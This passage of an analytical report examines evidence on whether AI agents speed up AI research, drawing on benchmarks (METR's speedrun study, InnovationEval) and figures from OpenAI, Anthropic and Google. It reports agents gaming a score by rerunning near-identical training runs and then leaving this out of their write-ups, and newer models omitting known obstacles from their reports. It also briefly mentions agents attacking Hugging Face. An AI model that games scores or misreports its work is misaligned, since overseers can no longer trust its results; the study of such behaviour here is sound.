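A stronger language model may not help much with this kind of tuning either. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tested how well twelve models adjust settings step by step, with each result expressed as a percentage of an anchor score. On a pretraining task with a limited budget, all twelve scored between 75.6% and 80.1% after five adjustments, with Claude in the middle at 77.7%. The choice of model mattered much more on some other tasks.

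*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examines whether agents search for new architectures or only adjust numbers within a fixed one. The changes that VibeCodeHQ lists from Karpathy's first search are numerical adjustments to the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the depth of the network, and a constant in how the model encodes word positions. The first three were among the 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues gave to the classical methods.

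### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test than a recipe that few people have tuned, which any method can easily improve. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time, and contributors have been improving the record since before 2025. It has also produced methods that are useful elsewhere, including the Muon optimiser.

METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare what agents and human experts achieve on a given budget. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent makes more progress per dollar than the human below that budget and less above it. This assumes that the agent runs out of useful ideas sooner, which METR considers a good description of current agents.

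METR first interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran six long agent searches starting from the March 2026 record, a training run of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

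At the top of that range, the agent's improvement is

$3,000 / ($2,500 per 1%) = 1.2%

which takes about one second off the record.

The logs of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, showed steadily better scores, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR reran them. METR's reruns did confirm improvements by the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their contributions.

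An agent that finds a 1.2% improvement for $3,000 may not find another 1.2% if a laboratory runs it again. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent can reach only some of the fruit, so a second search by the same agent finds little, but a stronger model can reach higher. On this view, agents may bring a burst of small improvements with each new model rather than a steady stream.

METR's estimate of the human cost is rough because it rests mainly on two people's recollections. The agents also used the hardware inefficiently, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR still expects that cheaper experiments would change the horizons little and would probably not raise the largest improvement the agents reached. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on NanoGPT. If they do, the results would overstate how well agents handle unfamiliar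 training code.

Other reports about the same contest are more impressive. In its survey of earlier work, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents exceeded its human baseline. Such reports are hard to compare with METR's figures because, as METR points out, developers tend to publish their successes, and it is often unclear how much human effort an equal gain would take.

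### Inventing a training method

The speedrun and autoresearch mostly concern pretraining. PostTrainBench (Rank et al., 2026) covers the later stages. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it gives an agent a fixed time to post-train small language models, which a program then scores on question-answering tests. An agent can do well on such a task by choosing known methods and running them competently. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim of one such case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna.

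In Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, two agents had 3,000 GPU-hours each to improve on a strong existing method. They had to invent, implement and test a new method without internet access. Human researchers had recently solved the same problem in a paper the agents had not seen. Owen and Bye used that paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), as the comparison. In SDPO, a model learns by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes.

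Only GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an improvement, and it was small. On a generous reading, its method gave 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

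Both agents exploited the scoring by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best results, which made a useless method look better by chance. This resembles the lucky scores in autoresearch, but here the transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory using these agents would have had to check the logs as well as the reports.

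Owen and Bye tested whether agents do much better when they already know the answer, using two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several poor results. In a separate test, they gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, which suggests that the agents had trouble making the right idea work as well as finding it.

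InnovationEval has so far covered only one method, and Epoch AI made the comparison hard by choosing a paper that had succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail, so a typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. The agents did not match a good human discovery, but we can't infer from this how they compare with an average research project.

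### Open-ended research questions

In all these tests, the agent has a number to improve. Researchers often have no such number and must first decide what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a major AI conference.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Neither was about training recipes, so the study is indirect evidence about recipe search, but it shows how agents handle ideas that a single short run cannot settle.

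The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate GPU credits. One paper received a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject) on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also found that their own first approaches resembled the agents' initial hypotheses.

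The agents first went wrong when they tested those hypotheses. They used small datasets, some of which they had made up, and dropped an idea as soon as it did badly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all its initial hypotheses and decided to write a paper about a negative result. AI reviewers recommended rejecting its drafts in ten rounds of revision. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never reconsidered the decision that had caused the problem.

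Early rejection would also hurt a search for training methods. A new optimiser may need its own learning rate and schedule before it beats one that people have tuned for years. An agent that drops it after one weak result will keep small adjustments to the old recipe, because those work at the first attempt. To prevent hasty decisions, Kirgis and colleagues made agents wait 48 hours before writing unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still committed too early.

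Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. The agents may have behaved differently because they had no single score to raise, though the two studies also used different models.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that two members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence how they conduct the research. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. They also repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, in software that OpenAI made for it, and saw nearly all the same failures, but two papers are still a very small sample.

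Some claims about newer models are more optimistic. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite an analysis claiming that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. Their own test, in political economy, had more mixed results. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

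### Do the tests underestimate the laboratories?

AI companies have better models and far more compute than the people who run public tests, so these results may understate what agents can do inside laboratories. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues each used less than $1,500 worth of model time in six days, while OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at list prices.

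Larger compute budgets can change results. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings suggesting that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. AISI has since run models with large budgets in several other fields, including software engineering and mathematics.

In the tests of AI research, however, a lack of money often did not limit the agents. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could see how much of their budget remained and were encouraged to spend it, but they stopped with more than half unspent. On the speedrun, METR's agents had continuous access to four large GPU machines and still ran out of useful changes. A laboratory could run many agents in parallel, but if they all try the same kinds of change, most of the extra searches will be wasted.

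The argument about better models is stronger. GPT-5.5 made real progress on the speedrun, whereas GPT-5 pursued apparent gains that were only noise. On OpenAI's internal research tasks of two to four hours, agents' estimated success rate doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Ferreira and colleagues used Opus 4.6, which is several versions old, so the tie they found between an agent and TPE may not hold for the models that laboratories use now.

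Laboratories can also train a model specifically for this work, using records of their past experiments. But their own recipes are much harder to improve than Karpathy's, because specialists have already tuned them and a convincing test of a new idea takes far longer than five minutes.

How much this matters depends on what kind of work drives progress at the frontier. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid gains wherever a program can check success, and gives the efficiency of existing AI systems as an example. Much of recipe search fits this description because a lower loss for the same compute is easy to recognise in a small run. Confirming that the improvement holds in a large run is still slow and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of improving a known score and how much depends on open-ended research.

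## What have OpenAI and Anthropic reported?

OpenAI and Anthropic know how their own frontier models were developed, and in 2026 both published figures on how much AI helps with that work. Most of the figures measure what agents do or how often they succeed. The evidence closest to training recipes comes from some OpenAI researchers, who described where their ideas came from.

OpenAI published two reports on research acceleration, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. In the September report, it announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figures cover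 more than the people who design training runs.

### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI measures agent use partly in dollars, at the list prices it charges outside customers. The August figures below come from its first report, and the September and October figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
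|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median rose almost fourfold in about two months. These amounts are not what OpenAI pays to run the agents, and they would be higher if researchers gave the same work to a more expensive model.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is 46 hours a day, or about two agents running around the clock. If people work five days a week, their agents run for about 8 workdays for each human workday, compared with 3.1 in mid-August.

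OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Planning includes deciding which data mixture or optimiser to test, so agents apparently wrote little about such decisions. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a good idea for a new optimiser may take three sentences, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. A small share of tokens could therefore still include important suggestions.

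The agents took over some technical support. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. But this count doesn't separate tests of safeguards from searches for a better training recipe, and August was an unusual month. OpenAI had tightened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Between 20 July and 6 August, experiments meant to test the new safeguards used most of the processors running reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models. After further restrictions on 7 August, the number of processors allocated to these models fell by another 59%, and researchers moved most of that capacity to other models.

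### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI estimated success rates for the September report by using an AI classifier on records of real work. It also estimated how long each task would take a person, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A task could count as a success even if people helped. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

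The November report counts tasks that agents completed on their own, so its success rates do not continue the September series. OpenAI reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

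In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the same data less favourably. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than in well-known forecasts. Both readings can be right, because agents can get much better at hard tasks while still failing too many easy ones. The 80% standard matters most for work that nobody will check. In recipe search, an agent with a 35% success rate can still be useful if a short training run reveals its failures using little compute.

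OpenAI warns that the improvement may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing inference code (the software that runs finished models). If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%, although the agents are no better. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem. Changes in delegation can also make the improvement look smaller than it is, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

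Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar and from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
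| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The tasks closest to recipe search are launching training runs and building environments, and agents fail at each about two-thirds of the time. A successful launch doesn't show that the agent chose good settings, because the researcher may have specified them. None of these figures covers choosing a learning rate, data mixture or optimiser.

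The agents' work also needs checking. According to TechRadar, agents struggle to plan experiments, and tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. These mistakes may be getting harder to spot. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), which reports that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. In a recipe search, such an omission could make a useless change look like an improvement.

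### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra?

For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers to say who had come up with the central ideas behind two flagship models, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report. Infobae gives the fullest account of the answers.

GPT-6 Astra's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, though AI models had helped implement those ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring gave the same answer for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

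The pretraining researchers gave different answers about GPT-6.2 Astra. They said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification.

This is the closest public evidence on whether AI improves the recipes of frontier models, because ideas in pretraining usually concern the data, the architecture or the optimiser. It suggests that by autumn 2026 an agent had contributed to at least one important change at OpenAI. The second researcher's account also fits the public tests, in which agents were better at adjusting an existing method than at inventing one.

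The interviews don't show how much Codex's suggestions helped. OpenAI has not said what the ideas were or how much training compute they saved. The researcher whose idea needed a modification might have found it a week later without Codex, or might never have found it. People's memories of joint work are also unreliable, and OpenAI employees may give Codex too much credit because their company sells it, or too little in order to protect their own.

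Asking about central ideas also misses much of what automated search does. A recipe has many settings, and a program could slightly improve fifty of them without producing an idea anyone would call central. People could therefore be right that all the main ideas were human even if software found a good part of the total gain.

The researchers still think they have better judgement than the agents about which ideas to pursue. One pretraining researcher agreed, but had no confidence that this would last.

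### How much OpenAI's researchers value their agents

iXBT reports that OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

These answers imply a rough value for the agents. If a team would accept 30% less compute to keep them, then it expects to achieve as much with agents and 70 processors as without agents and 100. The agents are then worth the same as multiplying the team's compute by

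1 / (1 − 0.30) = 1.43

The same calculation for headcount gives 1.67. The staff were more reluctant to give up compute than to give up colleagues, which suggests that compute limited their work more. But the question was hypothetical. The calculation also covers all the work that agents do for a team.

In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This comparison resembles the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement that OpenAI set in 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model meets the threshold if it helps about as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model meeting this threshold that OpenAI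 has released externally.

### OpenAI's measures of capability

OpenAI also reported that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best models from any developer have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

The first rate is 17% higher, but this is weak evidence that progress sped up. OpenAI's version includes its own benchmarks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on this version than on the original. The two rates also cover different periods. The difference of 2.4 points a year is smaller than the uncertainty in some individual scores. For example, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o1 model runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Even if progress did speed up, more compute could be the cause.

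In November, OpenAI published another measure that is closer to the pretraining recipe. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that the company showed how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is the average per token, in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 7 equally likely ones. In the GPT-3 experiment with muP, for instance, better settings and other small differences lowered the loss from 2.03 to 1.98, which lowers the perplexity from 7.6 to 7.2.

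Perplexity is useful here because post-training and training towards particular benchmarks don't affect it. But even with the same recipe, a larger model or one trained for longer will have a lower perplexity. To find the recipe's contribution, outsiders would need to know the training compute behind each point on the curve. They would also need to know that OpenAI measured every model on the same text, none of which was in the training data.

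### Anthropic's figures on code

Most of Anthropic's evidence is in *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. There is also a limit to how much faster code can speed up a whole project. If writing code originally took a share p of the time, and it becomes s times as fast, then Amdahl's law gives

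overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code took half of a project's time and is now eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. Anthropic has already had this problem with code review, which became a bottleneck when Claude started producing more code than people could easily check.

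In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also had Claude judge whether coding sessions succeeded without corrections from the user. For the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This rate is not comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and each company studied its own employees' requests.

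In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause, an obscure debugging option, in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. Claude was looking for a fault, and the search did not affect how well the models learned.

### The 52-fold speed-up

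Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up AI training code. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

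Anthropic warns against reading this factor as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The NanoGPT speedrun's code is already heavily tuned, and METR's best agents could gain only about 1% on it before people became cheaper to use. A frontier laboratory's training code is probably closer to the speedrun's than to the code in Anthropic's test.

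The test also measures how quickly code can complete the same training. A better recipe would instead make the model learn more from the same amount of computation. Developers benefit from both, and faster code lets them run more trials. But even if the 52-fold speed-up carried over to a frontier model, it would not mean that Claude had found better training settings.

The comparison between models is more informative because every model gets the same task. It shows that within a year Claude became much better at repeatedly changing code, running it and timing it. An agent needs the same skills to search for training recipes, although testing a recipe takes longer and gives noisier results.

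### Claude's own experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents searched for a training method. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Anthropic measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where S is the strong model's score with the new method, W is the weak supervisor's own score, and C is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If W were 60 and C were 80, for example, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 70.

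Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of running time and about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

This is a much better result than agents achieved in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. One likely reason is that Anthropic compared its agents with researchers who had a week, or perhaps 80 hours between them, while Epoch AI compared agents with a method from a finished paper. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious limitation for frontier training recipes.

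Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave Claude the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal as better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

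These are cases where the researcher is known to have chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of case they are facing, so always following Claude's advice would make some decisions worse and others better. The improvement between models is still relevant to recipe search, because deciding which trial to run next is a large part of the skill.

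Anthropic argues that such skills matter a lot because most progress is incremental. It says developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. The argument is plausible for recipes, which laboratories improve through many small trials, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of its models' improvement came from this process. One Anthropic employee describes a division of labour much like OpenAI's, in which people have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

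### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, a figure meant to summarise how much AI contributes to its work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Infobae, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

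Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role. The index can also jump after a moderate improvement in agents if many tasks were just below the level that counts as leading. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much of the improvement in Anthropic's models came from Claude. A lot of a laboratory's necessary work doesn't make the next model more capable, and a single good decision about training data can matter more than months of routine tasks.

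*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The warning appears in an amended S-1, the document that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Companies have to use an S-1 to disclose risks to investors, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic has reached the threshold, but it does suggest that the company thinks it could do so soon. After an 11-week review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

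Anthropic promised on 5 November to publish its own report on how fast it is progressing. No published version had been found by early December.

### What the figures measure

No figure from either company isolates recipe search or hyperparameter search. To do that, a company would have to report how much its models improved because of settings or methods found by automated search, with training compute held equal. The table groups the main figures by what they measure, with surveys and interviews listed separately because they record researchers' opinions and recollections.

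| What it measures | Company | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | OpenAI | Median agent use of $2,400 per researcher per day in October |
| Activity | OpenAI, via Infobae | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day |
| Activity | OpenAI | Record number of experiments per experimenter in August |
| Activity | Anthropic | 8 times as much merged code per engineer as in 2024 |
| Task success | OpenAI | 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours; 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours |
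| Task success | OpenAI | 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, 25% for inference code |
| Task success | Anthropic | 76% on the most open-ended coding problems |
| Task success | Anthropic | Small training program made about 3 times, later about 52 times, as fast |
| Task success | Anthropic | 97% of the gap recovered in the weak-supervisor experiment |
| Task success | Anthropic | Better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone wrong |
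| Share of work | Anthropic | Over 80% of merged code written by Claude |
| Share of work | Anthropic, via Infobae | 26% of AI research and development led by Claude |
| Capability gained | OpenAI, via TechRadar | 16.4 points a year on its own capability index |
| Capability gained | OpenAI, via Mowshowitz | Falling perplexity after pretraining |
| Researchers' accounts | OpenAI | Agents worth 30% of a team's compute or 40% of its headcount |
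| Researchers' accounts | OpenAI, via Infobae | Some pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra developed with Codex |
| Researchers' accounts | Anthropic | About 4 times as much output as without AI |

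## What have Google and other developers reported?

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that an AI tool called AlphaEvolve had made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a figure that links a particular change made by AI to a gain in training a frontier model. Other developers have reported faster code for their chips, better software around their agents, or simply that AI does a large part of the work.

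### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve computer programs by trial and error. It keeps many versions and can return to earlier ones, whereas Karpathy's autoresearch builds on a single best version. Keeping many versions helps because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure. A person supplies a working program, marks the sections that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats five steps:

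1. It picks one program from its database to modify, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, together with their scores and some instructions.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, specifying which lines to replace and what to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program on small tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder ones.
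5. It adds promising programs to the database with their scores.

The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

The database would be of little use if it filled up with near copies of the best program so far. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two methods that prevent this: island models, which evolve separate groups of programs side by side, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

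AlphaEvolve only works on problems where a computer can score the answer. The score can come from training a model, so the tool could in principle search for training recipes. In a small example of this, Novikov and colleagues started with a program that looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains a neural network. AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimiser, loss function, starting values and hyperparameter ranges. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, known since 1969.

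The same search would take far more computing for a language model. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, but AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates, even if early tests eliminate many of them. Measuring how fast code runs takes very little time by comparison, which may be why Google's published gains are mostly in speed.

### One per cent off Gemini's training time

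Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel does matrix multiplication, an operation used constantly in training language models. It cuts large matrices into tiles and works on one tile at a time. If the tiles are too large, they don't fit into the chip's fast memory, and if they are too small, the chip spends too much time moving data.

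The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers can have a program test many sizes, but they must repeat the tests whenever the shapes change. Or they can write a rule that picks a size for any shape, which takes a lot of expert work. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by how long the kernel took to run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the finished rule also worked on shapes that weren't used to find it.

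The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Google now uses it to train Gemini. The search took days. Engineers used to need several months for the same work according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

A 23% speed-up of one kernel saves so little overall because of Amdahl's law. If the kernel takes up a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then

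share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.187, so a 1% saving means p was about 5.3%. Out of every 100 hours of training, the kernel took about 5.3 hours before the change and 4.3 hours after it. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5.3% shorter.

The 5.3% is a rough estimate, because Google's average may give rare matrix shapes the same weight as common ones. If the common shapes gained less than 23%, the kernel must have taken more than 5.3% of the time.

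A 1% saving is still worthwhile because it cuts $1 million from the cost of a $100 million training run, and later runs that use the kernel benefit too. The saving corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01. Karpathy's agent achieved 1.11 or 1.12, but on a small model, whereas AlphaEvolve improved on experts' work in code used to train a frontier model.

The new rule doesn't change what Gemini learns, because the kernel still performs the same multiplication. AlphaEvolve made the training run cheaper but didn't change the data, architecture or hyperparameters. Google's figure is therefore good evidence that a language model has helped to train a frontier model, but not that one has found a better training recipe.

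### AlphaEvolve's other uses

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on other parts of its computing systems. The table combines results from Novikov and colleagues with one from Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*.

| Component | Reported result | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power | Slightly more compute for everything, including training |
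| Attention kernel on GPUs | 32% faster | Speeds up a finished model, not its training |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | Possible benefit once the chip is in use |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Found in two days instead of months | No figure published |

The circuit example shows how AI's contribution can be overstated. AlphaEvolve's change was correct, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that Google's ordinary chip-design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. The chip would have had the improvement anyway, so AlphaEvolve's main contribution was to find it earlier.

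By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google DeepMind's update mentions progress on neural network building blocks and synthetic data generation, both of which could be part of a training recipe, but gives no measurements for either. It also gives no new figure for training time, so it is unclear whether AlphaEvolve has shortened Gemini's training further since the 1% gain reported in 2025.

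The update also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. This gain is much larger than Gemini's, probably because Klarna's code, like the code in Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, was less heavily tuned to begin with. Other AI developers could also be using AlphaEvolve. Google announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made the tool generally available in July 2026.

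Google's most detailed example of AlphaEvolve designing a model involves a probe, a very small and simple classifier that reads a language model's internal signals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers gave AlphaEvolve a basic probe and let it search for a better architecture. The new probe closed about half the gap in test error between the basic probe and the best possible one. For example, if the basic probe had an error rate of 4% and the best possible rate was 2%, the new probe's rate would be 3%.

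AlphaEvolve needed a lot of human help to do this. The researchers typically ran a small search first and checked the results on data that AlphaEvolve had not used. They then worked out why those results were worse than the scores it had been optimising, fixed the problem, and started a larger search. Misleading scores were also a problem in public tests of agents. A search for a better way to train Gemini would probably need similar checks, but each one would take far more compute.

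### Google's code and its safety assessments

Google also reports how much of its new code AI generates. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2024 that the share was more than a quarter (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026, he wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that it had reached 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (Pichai, 2026).

People wrote about 75% of Google's new code in 2024 and 25% in 2026, but these percentages don't show how much more code Google produces. If people still write as much as before, the total has tripled. If the total hasn't changed, they write a third as much. The percentages also cover the whole company, including products such as Search and Maps, so they don't show how much AI contributes to Gemini's training code.

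Pichai adds that agents and engineers working together completed one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. This is a real comparison, but it covers a single project that Google chose to mention. Moving existing code to a new system is also a different kind of work from choosing data or an optimiser.

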